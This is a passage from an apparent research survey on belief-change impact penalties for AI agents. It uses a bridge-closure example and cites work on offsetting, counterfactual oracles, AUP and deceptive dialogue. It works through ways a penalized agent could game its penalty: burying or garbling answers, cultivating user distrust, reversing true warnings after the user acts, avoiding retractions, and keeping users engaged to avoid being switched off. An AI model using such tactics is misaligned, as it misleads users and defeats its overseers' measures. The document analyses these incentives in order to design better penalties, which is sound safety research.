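Rewarding the agent for what the user believes seems to be the best protection against buried answers. Because the designer can't observe beliefs, this might require quizzing the user. If the quiz and the penalty measure beliefs at different times, the agent can inform the user before the quiz and retract the information afterwards.

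### Ways of being ignored

The simplest way to keep people from reading a message is to make it long, and jargon keeps those who do read it from understanding it. A highway engineer would understand from "Asset B14: full restriction, all classes, from 18:00" that the bridge is closed, but most drivers wouldn't.

The agent can also give the information when the user is distracted, such as by reading the notice aloud while they are on the phone. This works only if the user misses the message. A user who learns of the closure only on reaching the barrier still changes their beliefs, so delay alone doesn't reduce the penalty unless the training system has already measured those beliefs.

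The agent can also tell someone who won't act on the information. If the penalty covers only the driver's beliefs, the agent can tell the child in the back seat. If it covers everyone but measures choices instead of probabilities, the agent can tell a neighbour who never drives.

An agent can undermine its own credibility while telling the truth, for example by saying, "I often get roads wrong, but I think the bridge is closed." This differs from an ordinary hedge if the agent's record on roads is good.

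Finally, the agent can say only what the person was about to learn anyway. If the radio is about to announce the closure, an agent under an inaction baseline can mention it a minute earlier. It earns its text reward, and the user's beliefs differ from the baseline for only that minute. The user believes the message but gains almost nothing from it. Armstrong and Levinstein's AI does something similar when it imitates the chatbot that would otherwise have answered.

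### Disclosures that nobody reads

Companies have been in a similar position for decades. The law requires them to state loan terms or privacy rules, and they comply by issuing the statement, even though they might lose business if customers acted on it. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) surveys the results. In one of its examples, the website PC Pitstop put a clause in a software licence offering $1,000 to a user who responded to it. The first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence, and most of those read little of it.

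People also miss information when the speaker wants them to have it, so an unread notice doesn't prove that anyone meant it to go unread. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe researchers who posted patients an explanation of how their health plans paid doctors, then telephoned to repeat it and quiz them. Most patients still couldn't answer more than half of the questions. Nutrition labels have done better. Sales of the highest-fat salad dressings fell after labelling became compulsory, though Ben-Shahar and Schneider question how much of the drop the labels caused.

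Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, isolated the motive in a laboratory. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could present it as a single number or as up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The sender earned more the higher the receiver guessed, and the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. If receivers took long sums as a sign of a low number, every sender with more than a 1 would report simply. But senders used five numbers or fewer less than half of the time. Those with a 3 or lower moved towards sums of 15 numbers or more, and those with middling numbers used such sums about a third of the time. Receivers guessed too high in both cases, and kept doing so in later rounds even though they learned the true number after each one.

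According to Jin and colleagues, withholding information, unlike complexity, doesn't stay effective when receivers get repeated feedback. They attribute part of the difference to overconfidence. About a third of the participants overestimated their score on a maths test, and someone who trusts their own addition has less reason to ask why the sender made the sum so long. A penalized agent's regular users may likewise learn what its silence means without learning to search its long answers. The parallel is incomplete because the experiment's senders wanted to push guesses up, whereas the penalty gives an agent reason to avoid moving beliefs at all. Complexity also has honest uses. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* cites evidence that company managers sometimes add it to convey more detail and sometimes to make reports harder to understand.

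### Gaining from distrust

An agent that talks to the same user for months doesn't need to bury each answer if it can get the user to stop believing what it says. Suppose the user asks every evening whether the bridge is open, and correctly believes that it is open on 60% of nights. If the user trusts the agent, truthful answers produce an average divergence of 0.673, so at λ = 0.5 the agent incurs an average penalty of about 0.34 per evening. An agent whose user ignores it incurs no penalty, and still receives the full task reward if a grader scores its text.

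If the penalty also covers beliefs about the agent, the agent is penalized for making the user distrust it. If the user gave only a 0.05 probability to the agent's road reports being worthless, convincing them of this carries a penalty of 1.5, the same as admitting an equally unexpected mistake. The plan's benefits make up for this penalty in five evenings, so the plan is worthwhile in a long relationship but not in a single conversation. This calculation compares the user's beliefs each evening with those they held at the start of that evening. Under an inaction baseline, the user's low opinion of the agent would be penalized again every evening, and the plan would never be worthwhile. If the penalty covers only beliefs about the bridge, losing the user's trust adds no penalty under either baseline.

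An agent rewarded for outcomes has less reason to do this. At λ = 0.5 it averages 0.66 an evening if the user trusts it and 0.60 if the user ignores it. The plan also works only if the user seldom checks. Someone who keeps finding the bridge closed after the agent said so will start to believe the agent again, whatever it says about itself. Being wrong every time wouldn't help the agent either, because the user could believe the opposite of what it says.

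Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest give their listeners a reason to distrust them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied the effects of such disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. In the experiment, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value to estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some estimators whose advisers were paid for high guesses could read about this incentive in a note in large bold type under the suggestion.

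| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the advice by $4, and estimators' errors grew because they didn't discount the advice enough. Their average guess was almost exactly right only because people tended to underestimate the jars, and individual guesses varied widely. In a second experiment, advisers suggested house prices, which they could judge better, and their average suggestion rose from $236,137 without disclosure to $255,394 with it.

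Cain's two explanations are that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect from listeners, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned. The finding is disputed. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that in later experiments, disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback or could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that those experiments made deliberate lying unrealistically easy to recognize.

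Like Cain's advisers, a penalized agent would adjust its words to how much it expects listeners to believe. But the advisers wanted influence, so they exaggerated more when they expected people to discount their advice. A penalized agent would benefit if people discounted what it said, because it could then speak more plainly and receive a smaller penalty. The explanation based on guilt has no obvious counterpart in a numerical reward.

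The human evidence also suggests that self-discrediting works less well than the calculation implies. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. An agent that calls itself unreliable and then says the bridge is closed may therefore still change the user's belief and incur the penalty.

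### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads it

A system can be rewarded only for unread answers and still have no reason to make them unreadable. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose one called a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, and theirs is meant to prevent it from manipulating people through its answers. It works as follows:

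- The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F.
- With a small probability, a chance event E, which they call an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer.
- If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.

The score must reward honest estimates, as −(F − o)² does. The oracle then does best by answering E(F|E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

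The penalized agent gains by making the user less likely to absorb its message. The oracle can't affect whether people see its answer, because that is random, and it must give the same answer in both cases. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle no longer gains from manipulating people because its reward doesn't depend on what happens when they read the answer.

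People can still learn from the answer when the fact doesn't depend on their reading it. The bridge is closed at seven whether or not the user read the oracle's answer at six, so the answer that is best if it gets erased is also correct if the user reads it. This approach fails when reading the answer changes the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, and made each published prediction partly fulfil itself. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 after the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions, but not when people did.

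That mismatch is sometimes useful. If a city asks how many cars will reach the closed bridge tonight, the oracle might answer 200, and the city can put up signs so that hardly any do. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) recommends such oracles for identifying risks because a good warning should prevent what it predicts. It also describes a version in which the erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so no real answer has to be hidden.

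The design works only if someone specifies the question precisely enough for an automatic system to score the answer, and asking whether a treatment works is useful only if people will test the treatment after an erasure. The reward also doesn't favour clear explanations, so the oracle suits questions with numerical answers. A belief-change penalty would undermine the design by again giving the oracle a reason to be hard to understand. An erased answer changes no one's beliefs, so the penalty would apply only when people read the answer. If erasures happened once in 100 questions, the penalty would apply 99 times as often as the score.

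### How well the agent must know its listener

To bury an answer, an agent only needs to know which of two versions the user is less likely to take in. For fine print, it can predict this well enough from the licence study by Bakos and colleagues, without information about any particular shopper. If the grader deducts c for burying, then burying increases the agent's reward only if the user's probabilities of taking in the two versions differ by more than c/(λD). For the user at the river, with λ = 0.5 and a deduction of 0.1, this threshold is about 0.22, so the agent can misjudge both probabilities considerably and still choose correctly. It may not need an explicit model of the user, since training reinforces whatever wording received more reward, and the program that predicts the penalty already contains a model of the listener.

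Other forms require the agent to know more about the user. To choose a bad moment, the agent has to know that the user is distracted now, and to benefit from distrust, it has to predict the user's trust over several evenings.

If the agent expects the user to miss a buried notice but the user reads it, the user takes the detour and the mistake does no harm. If the training system computes the penalty from a prediction of the user's belief, the agent incurs almost no penalty and keeps burying notices. If the system uses the user's own report instead, the agent loses 0.46 and has a reason to hide the next notice better. The opposite mistake is worse for the user. An agent rewarded for outcomes may write a notice that it expects the user to read, but the user misses it and drives to the closed bridge.

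Errors in the predictor also affect which messages the agent chooses. If the agent compares 50 drafts, and the predictor overestimates the effect of some and underestimates that of others, the draft with the lowest predicted effect is likely to be one it has underestimated. That draft may be persuasive in a way the predictor doesn't recognize, so an agent that gains from changing the user's beliefs can send it and incur little penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that an AI that predicts poorly will tend to measure a smaller impact. They also worry that, because the AI calculates the penalty with its own probability estimates, changing how it processes the inputs to those estimates could change what the penalty measures.

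## Undoing the effect afterwards

Offsetting is possible because the training system compares the user's belief with the baseline after the agent has collected its task reward. The agent gives a plain answer, collects the reward when the user acts on it, and can then work to remove that belief before the system checks it. Researchers have demonstrated this behaviour in simulated agents that move objects.

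### The vase on the conveyor belt

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a vase to the end of the belt, where it falls off and breaks. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no reward for moving. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off the belt and leave it off.

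If the agent did nothing, the vase would soon break. With an inaction baseline, an intact vase beside the belt therefore counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. The agent can avoid this by collecting its reward of 50, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

In a revised version of the paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines and deviation measures. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline. Relative reachability measures how many states are harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. Attainable utility measures how much the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals has changed. A discounted measure counts a slow route to a state as a partial loss, while an undiscounted one counts only whether a route exists. For each combination, the researchers tried eight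 penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour.

| Deviation measure | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Puts the vase back | Leaves it off |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Leaves it off | Leaves it off |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Puts the vase back | Leaves it off |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Leaves it off | Leaves it off |
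| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | Puts the vase back | Leaves it off |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sometimes puts it back | Leaves it off |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses | Puts the vase back | Leaves it off |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, on a scale where 1 means leaving the vase off the belt and 0 means putting it back, so the penalty caused the offsetting. Reducing the penalty's weight doesn't remove the incentive. Once the agent has its reward of 50, it loses nothing by putting the vase back, so even a slight penalty is enough to make it do so. The undiscounted measures that count only losses avoid the problem. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so they don't penalize it, and the agent has nothing to offset.

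A baseline fixed at the starting state also kept the vase safe, since the vase starts out intact. But in another grid world, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. Similarly, an agent that keeps the user away from the radio prevents a change in beliefs that would have happened without the agent.

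### Comparing each action with doing nothing

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it incurs the penalty once, as it earns the reward. From then on, doing nothing leaves the vase off the belt and intact, so putting it back would be a new deviation from the baseline.

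Comparing only the next state would miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing more. The training system runs one rollout from the state after the action and another from the state that would have resulted without it, then compares the two.

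Turner and colleagues used this baseline in attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a) for each, meaning how well it could do at goal i after taking action a in state s. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

divided by a scaling term and multiplied by λ. The absolute value means that the agent incurs a penalty for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

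AUP was tested in five grid worlds, including a version of the vase problem. Rescuing the vase earned 1 point, and putting it back took 2 points off a score that the agent couldn't see. AUP left the vase off the belt, as did an ordinary agent with no penalty. A variant that differed from AUP only in its inaction baseline put the vase back, although it passed the other four tests. This is good evidence that the baseline causes offsetting, at least in worlds this small. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes AUP as a comparison with a fixed baseline action and builds on it with a method that adjusts λ while the system runs.

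### From vases to beliefs

In an older example from discussions of low-impact AI, someone tells an AI to paint all cars pink and change as little else as possible. The owners would notice that their cars are pink, which is a further change, and the AI could prevent this by obscuring people's vision. Similarly, an AI that cured cancer could return the death rate to its old level by killing people. In both cases the AI would cancel the consequences that made the task worth doing.

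In the river example, the agent can undo its effect on the user's belief with a remark. Suppose the bridge is closed, but the user gives this a probability of only 0.2. The agent tells the user it is closed, and their belief rises to 0.95. They take the detour, and the agent earns its reward of 1. The agent then mentions that the closure notice may be out of date, and the user's belief falls to 0.25.

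Suppose the deviation measure is the absolute difference in probability, and the user would have stayed at 0.2 without the agent. If the training system measures the user's belief only at the end, the reversal cuts the penalty from 0.75λ to 0.05λ. With a stepwise baseline, the agent incurs 0.75λ for the warning and another 0.70λ for the reversal, a total of 1.45λ.

| What the agent does | Total reward, penalty read at the end | Total reward, stepwise penalty |
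|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Warns the user | 1 − 0.75λ | 1 − 0.75λ |
| Warns the user, then reverses | 1 − 0.05λ | 1 − 1.45λ |

With the end reading, reversing the change in belief is better for the agent at any positive penalty weight λ, as it was for the agent with the vase. More readings strengthen the incentive to reverse. Suppose the system reads the user's belief every ten minutes for an hour, and the user reaches the turning after 15 minutes. An agent that leaves the user informed incurs a penalty of 6 × 0.75λ = 4.5λ, while one that reverses the change after the turning incurs 0.75λ + 5 × 0.05λ = 1.0λ. At λ = 0.3, leaving the user informed scores −0.35, staying silent scores 0, and reversing after the turning scores 0.70.

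The user has crossed the river but no longer knows that the bridge is closed. They may try to take it on the way home or tell a friend it is probably fine. The stepwise penalty prevents the reversal, but at high weights the user also fails to cross. At λ = 4, the agent still scores 0.80 under the end reading by warning the user and then reversing the warning. Under the stepwise penalty, a warning scores −2, and even a hedge that moves the user's belief only to 0.5 scores −0.2, so the agent stays silent and the user drives to the closed bridge.

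The stepwise penalty works here because it counts movement in either direction. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a penalty by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that also applies at every step but is based on the change in distance from the baseline. If we ignore discounting, the warning would add 0.75λ to the total penalty of the agent at the river, and the reversal would subtract 0.70λ. These changes add up to the deviation at the end, so the agent still has an incentive to offset.

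The stepwise penalty also depends on the deviation measure. With the absolute difference, moving a user's belief from 0.2 to 0.95 incurs the same total penalty in one remark or in fifteen. With the squared difference, a single remark incurs 0.5625λ, while fifteen remarks that each shift the belief by 0.05 incur 15 × 0.0025λ = 0.0375λ. A stepwise baseline with a squared measure therefore penalizes this gradual persuasion one-fifteenth as much as a single remark, whether the claim is true or false.

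The undiscounted measures that kept the vase off the belt are less useful for beliefs. If a user's belief can always be brought back to 0.2, a measure that counts only irreversible changes does not penalize the warning or most lies. If the designer includes the user's memory of hearing the claim in the state, every statement becomes irreversible and is penalized.

The stepwise baseline is at least easier to estimate. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri point out that simulating inaction from the start accumulates much more uncertainty than simulating it from the last step. It is easier to predict what a user will believe in a minute than what they would believe tonight if the agent had said nothing since morning, because during the day they might have heard the radio or met a neighbour.

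### Taking back a mistake

Suppose the bridge is open, but the agent misread the notice and told the user it was closed, raising their belief in the closure from 0.2 to 0.9. An honest agent would retract the claim. A retraction that returns the belief to 0.2 adds 0.70λ to a stepwise penalty, but it reduces the penalty by 0.70λ if the training system measures the belief only at the end.

| Second statement | Penalty read at the end | Stepwise penalty |
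|---|---|---|
| Casts doubt on a true warning (0.95 to 0.25) | Falls by 0.70λ | Rises by 0.70λ |
| Retracts a false warning (0.9 to 0.2) | Falls by 0.70λ | Rises by 0.70λ |

Each penalty gives the agent the right incentive in one case and the wrong one in the other. The user's beliefs change in almost the same way in both cases, and only the state of the bridge distinguishes them. So a penalty computed from beliefs alone can't discourage the first statement without also discouraging the second.

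Under the stepwise penalty, the agent retracts in full only if this earns it enough task reward. Before the turning, a retraction puts the user on the right road and earns a reward of 1, so the agent retracts when λ is below about 1.43. After the turning, a retraction earns nothing, so the agent leaves the mistake uncorrected at any positive λ. Any penalty for revealing that it was wrong would add to this disincentive.

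Measuring belief change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence discourages retraction even more. Moving the user's belief from 0.9 back to 0.2 produces a divergence of 1.36, compared with 1.15 for the false warning itself. If the user had believed the warning with a probability of 0.99, moving back to 0.2 would produce 3.19. The divergence grows without limit as the user approaches certainty, so the agent gains less from correcting a mistake the more firmly people believe it.

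The agent also incurs a stepwise penalty for updating a report that was correct when it was made. For example, the agent might tell the user at six that the bridge is closed, then at nine that it has reopened. An inaction baseline rewards the second message, because the user would still think the bridge was probably open if the agent had sent neither message.

Explaining something in stages causes a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues observe that an inaction rollout assumes the agent takes its current action and then does nothing, so an agent that jumps can't count on landing properly. Suppose an assistant first writes that there is a closure on the bridge tonight, and then that it applies only to lorries. A car driver's probability that the bridge is closed to them might go from 0.2 to 0.8 and then to 0.1, for a total stepwise penalty of 1.3λ. The penalty for a single message with both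 facts would be 0.1λ. Assistants can often put everything in one message, but a tutor who starts with a simplified account and refines it later can't.

### When undoing is the right thing to do

The stepwise baseline also has a fault with physical objects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door.

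With a stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the vase will break. Closing the door later doesn't remove this penalty. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase becomes the baseline and the agent has no reason to prevent the break. With an inaction baseline, the vase is still intact in the baseline, so the agent gains by closing the door.

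Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes its own earlier action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline in their 2020 paper, although a year earlier, in the revised version of their 2018 paper, they favoured the stepwise baseline. Their argument relies on the worked example, because none of the environments in the 2020 experiments contains such a door.

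They distinguish the two kinds of offsetting by whether the effect belongs to the task. Saving the vase on the belt was the task, so putting it back undoes what the agent was meant to do. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, so closing it afterwards is desirable. Lindner and colleagues likewise consider it desirable to undo a step that was instrumental to the task, but not to undo a consequence of completing it.

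An assistant should sometimes undo its effect on a person's beliefs. Suppose it tests whether a user's phone displays traffic alerts by sending a false one that says the bridge is closed. The user briefly believes the alert, so the assistant should explain that it was a test. An inaction baseline rewards this explanation, while a stepwise baseline adds a penalty for it.

When the agent warns the user about the bridge, however, its task is to get the user onto the right road, and the user's belief is a means to that end. This distinction therefore implies that the agent should restore the user's ignorance once they have taken that road, just as it should close the door. Most users would object, because they regard what they learned as theirs to keep.

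Lindner and colleagues sketch a formal version. If a designer has a causal graph of the task, the consequences of reaching the goal are the nodes that the goal state directly causes. The agent must not offset those nodes but may offset anything else. In the bridge example, the goal state is a user on the detour. The belief that the bridge is closed is a cause of that state, not a consequence, so this rule allows the agent to offset it.

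The rule protects the user's belief only if the designer makes the user's knowledge the goal. It then also protects the consequences of that knowledge, such as the user warning a neighbour. But it also protects harm that follows from how the agent reached the goal. If the agent paints the cars pink with self-replicating machines, the spread of the machines also follows from the cars being painted. Likewise, if the agent frightened the user so that they would remember its warning, the fear might count as a consequence of the user knowing.

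### Rewarding knowledge that lasts

Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the inaction baseline, so that the agent still closes doors, and using the task reward to protect the effects people want. The designer rewards every state in which the task is complete, not only the action that completes it. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each step the vase is intact has a reason to leave it off the belt. They argue that this is a fair demand because a designer should be able to specify the task, even if they can't list everything the agent should leave alone.

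For beliefs, the designer would reward the agent as long as the user still knows that the bridge is closed. If the penalty applies once at the end, reversing the belief change lowers the penalty by 0.70λ, so the reward for lasting knowledge has to exceed that amount. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the general proposal, and each has a counterpart for beliefs.

A completed task can have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it ignore those side effects. Suppose the designer, to be safe, sets a reward of 1.5λ for lasting knowledge. Keeping the user's belief at 0.95 instead of letting it drift to 0.25 then gives the agent a net gain of 0.80λ. The agent therefore benefits from any method that keeps the user convinced, as long as the method's other effects on beliefs add up to less than 0.80. It could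 make the user afraid of bridges in general, or turn them against a friend who says this one is open.

Many tasks are also never complete. The user who asks about a bridge wants one fact, and a designer can reward that. A student working with a tutor for a year learns thousands of things, some of which the tutor should later replace with better versions. To protect what the student has learned, the designer would have to specify which beliefs belong to the task at each stage. That is close to listing everything worth preserving, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

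The last objection is that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes the task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. An assistant rewarded for every minute that the user stays informed would gain by keeping the conversation open, or by talking the user out of closing the app. The designer could reduce this incentive by giving a fixed reward based on what the user believes at a set time, whether or not the agent is still running. The agent could then undo the belief after that time to reduce its penalty, unless the penalty has already been measured by then.

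### A limited time window

Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that offsetting was unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline. Naiff and Goel discuss the closest later proposal, a compromise in which the agent plans over a window of a fixed number of steps. The penalty compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the window began. Within the window, the agent can undo its own effects without extra penalty. When the next window begins, whatever the agent has already done becomes part of the baseline.

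They think offsetting over a short period is often useful and seldom does much harm. A robot that opens a door to carry in the groceries should close it again. Undoing something done long ago is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

A window can distinguish the two follow-up statements about the bridge if the timing is right. Suppose the window lasts half an hour and the user reaches the turning after 40 minutes. If the agent raises a false alarm and retracts it within ten minutes, the user's belief is back at 0.2 when the window closes, and the penalty is zero. If the agent gives a true warning, it has to leave the belief in place until the turning, so it incurs a penalty of 0.75λ when the first window closes. Casting doubt on the warning afterwards adds 0.70λ in the second window.

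This works only when the agent finds its mistakes quickly and the user acts slowly. A driver who asks at the turning acts within seconds, so the agent has most of the half hour left to undo a true answer. If the agent discovers a mistake the next day, the window has closed and retracting the mistake carries the full stepwise penalty. The agent can also schedule a message to arrive after the window closes. Naiff and Goel acknowledge that their compromise still allows offsetting inside the window and misses delayed effects after it.

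### What people remember and repeat

A vase put back on the belt is in the same position as before, but a user whose belief has gone from 0.2 to 0.95 and back to 0.25 still remembers the conversation. They may still partly rely on the warning after the agent has cast doubt on it. If their belief falls only to 0.6, the reversal still saves the agent 0.35λ if the penalty is measured at the end. The agent then has a reason to cast more doubt, which misleads the user further because the bridge is closed.

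Someone who talks to the agent every evening may also notice the pattern. If the agent always casts doubt on its warnings after the user has crossed the river, its doubts carry no information, and a user who understands this keeps their belief at 0.95. Offsetting therefore works best on people who don't know the agent well, or when the agent sometimes has an honest reason for its doubts. The habit also makes honest retractions less effective, because a user who has learned to ignore "the notice may be out of date" will ignore it even when it is true.

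Other users will conclude that the agent is unreliable. If the penalty covers beliefs about the agent, a fall in the user's confidence in it from 0.9 to 0.7 adds a penalty of 0.20λ, which is less than the 0.70λ the agent avoids. An agent rewarded for the user's route faces a larger loss on later evenings. If a warning now moves the user only to 0.45, they take the bridge anyway and the agent loses 1. It therefore has a reason to stop reversing before the user's trust falls that far. An agent rewarded only for its text has no such reason, and gains from distrust just as it would if it had discredited itself beforehand.

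Users also pass on what they hear. Suppose the user tells two friends about the closure before the agent reverses the user's belief, and each friend's belief in the closure rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If the penalty covers everyone's beliefs, the reversal lowers it from 1.95λ to 1.25λ, because only the user's belief is reversed. This leaves the friends better informed about the bridge than the user. If the agent reverses the user's belief before the user phones the friends, the penalty is 0.05λ. The agent therefore gains by acting as soon as the user has turned off, or by asking the user not to share the news.

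With a stepwise baseline, whether the agent is penalised for these friends' new beliefs depends on the rollouts. Turner and colleagues intend the baseline to allow for other people's responses to what the agent does. Without rollouts, the penalty counts only the change in the user's belief when the agent speaks. By the time the friends hear the news, the user already knows it and would pass it on even if the agent did nothing further, so the baseline includes the friends' new beliefs and the agent isn't penalised for them. An agent that gains from spreading a rumour can then tell one talkative person and be penalised for changing only one belief. Long rollouts make the penalty count the friends' beliefs too, but the training system must then predict whom the user will phone.

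## What trained systems show, and how to test for evasion

No published study appears to have trained a language model under a penalty on how much its users' beliefs change, although the literature is so large that one could easily exist. The agents that put the vase back on the belt and the agents that learned to hide their goals are direct evidence of evasion, but none of them talked to anyone. The evidence on language models is indirect and comes from a recommender system with a penalty for shifting preferences, a language model with a penalty for misleading a simulated listener, and assistants trained not to give harmful answers. Experiments with human participants also show how well researchers can currently measure or predict a change in belief.

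### A recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes what is probably the method most similar to a belief-change penalty. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement can increase it by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The researchers wanted to predict such shifts before deployment and train the system to avoid them.

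The researchers used simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Each user's preference is a direction, given as an angle that starts near 130 degrees. At each step the recommender shows a list of items, the user picks one, and the user's preference may then drift towards whatever they expect to see more of. Users choose more predictably near 80 and 270 degrees, so the recommender can get more engagement there. The researchers deliberately built in this incentive to shift preferences, and note that real platforms may not have it.

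The penalty compares users' preferences with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designer is willing to trust. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is how the preferences would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The deviation measure asks how much less the chosen items would have been worth to the user under the baseline preferences. If r is the items' value to the user as they now are, r₀ their value under the initial preferences and rₙ their value under the random-recommender preferences, the penalized system maximizes r + r₀ + rₙ. Dividing by 3 gives the usual form of an impact penalty:

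r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − rₙ)

The system maximizes engagement minus two penalties, each weighted by one third. The table gives each system's totals when the researchers trained and scored it using the users' true preferences. A short-sighted system considers only the next choice, and a long-term one plans ahead.

| System | Engagement (r) | Value under initial preferences (r₀) | Value under random-recommender preferences (rₙ) | Sum |
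|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The system was trained to maximize its sum, so a high sum is not surprising, and the movement of users' preferences is better evidence. Without the penalty, the system moved preferences away from where they started and gathered them in one region, while with it they stayed closer to both baselines.

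A real designer would have to estimate users' preferences from their behaviour. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of lists and choices, and used it in place of the true users to train the recommender. Measured against the true preferences, the penalized system still scored much better than the unpenalized one, by 15.52 to 3.36. However, the researchers had given the network the rule for how a preference turns into a choice, which made the estimation easier.

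The experiment shows that a system can learn under such a penalty, even when the baseline is estimated. It can't show whether the penalty suppresses information, because nothing in the simulation is true or false and the recommender can't stay silent, since it has to show a list at every step. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained only to match users' initial preferences would actively try to keep those preferences from changing, much as the agent that keeps the user away from the radio tries to keep the user's beliefs from changing.

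### A language model with a penalty for misleading its listener

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a language model on what its listener ends up believing. In their main task, one model plays a seller who wants a buyer, played by another model, to come and see a house. The seller knows the truth about five features of the house. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each one as the conversation goes on.

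Their measure, belief misalignment, is how much further the buyer's beliefs are from the truth at the end than at the start, divided by the number of messages the seller sends. They compare it with an older measure, deceptive regret, which averages how far each message moves the buyer's beliefs in any direction. Deceptive regret is therefore the kind of belief-change measure a penalty would use. The bridge example shows how the two differ. The bridge is closed, the user gives a probability of 0.4 that it is closed, and the agent sends one message.

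| What the agent does | Belief misalignment | Deceptive regret |
|---|---|---|
| Convinces the user that the bridge is closed | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Convinces the user that the bridge is open | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Deceptive regret gives the honest answer a higher deception score than the lie, a fault that Abdulhai and colleagues point out themselves. Even so, it matched human judgement fairly well. When 20 people rated the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues, their ratings had a correlation of 0.738 with deceptive regret and 0.788 with belief misalignment.

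That seems to conflict with the study by Shen and colleagues, which found almost no relation between the size of a person's belief change and automated ratings of honesty. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues used sellers, fundraisers, bargainers and a nutritionist arguing a point. When a speaker is usually trying to persuade, a large change in belief is often a misleading one. Shen and colleagues studied everyday advice, and their participants reported their own beliefs. If this explanation is right, a penalty on the size of belief change would detect deception best in sales talk and worst in ordinary question answering.

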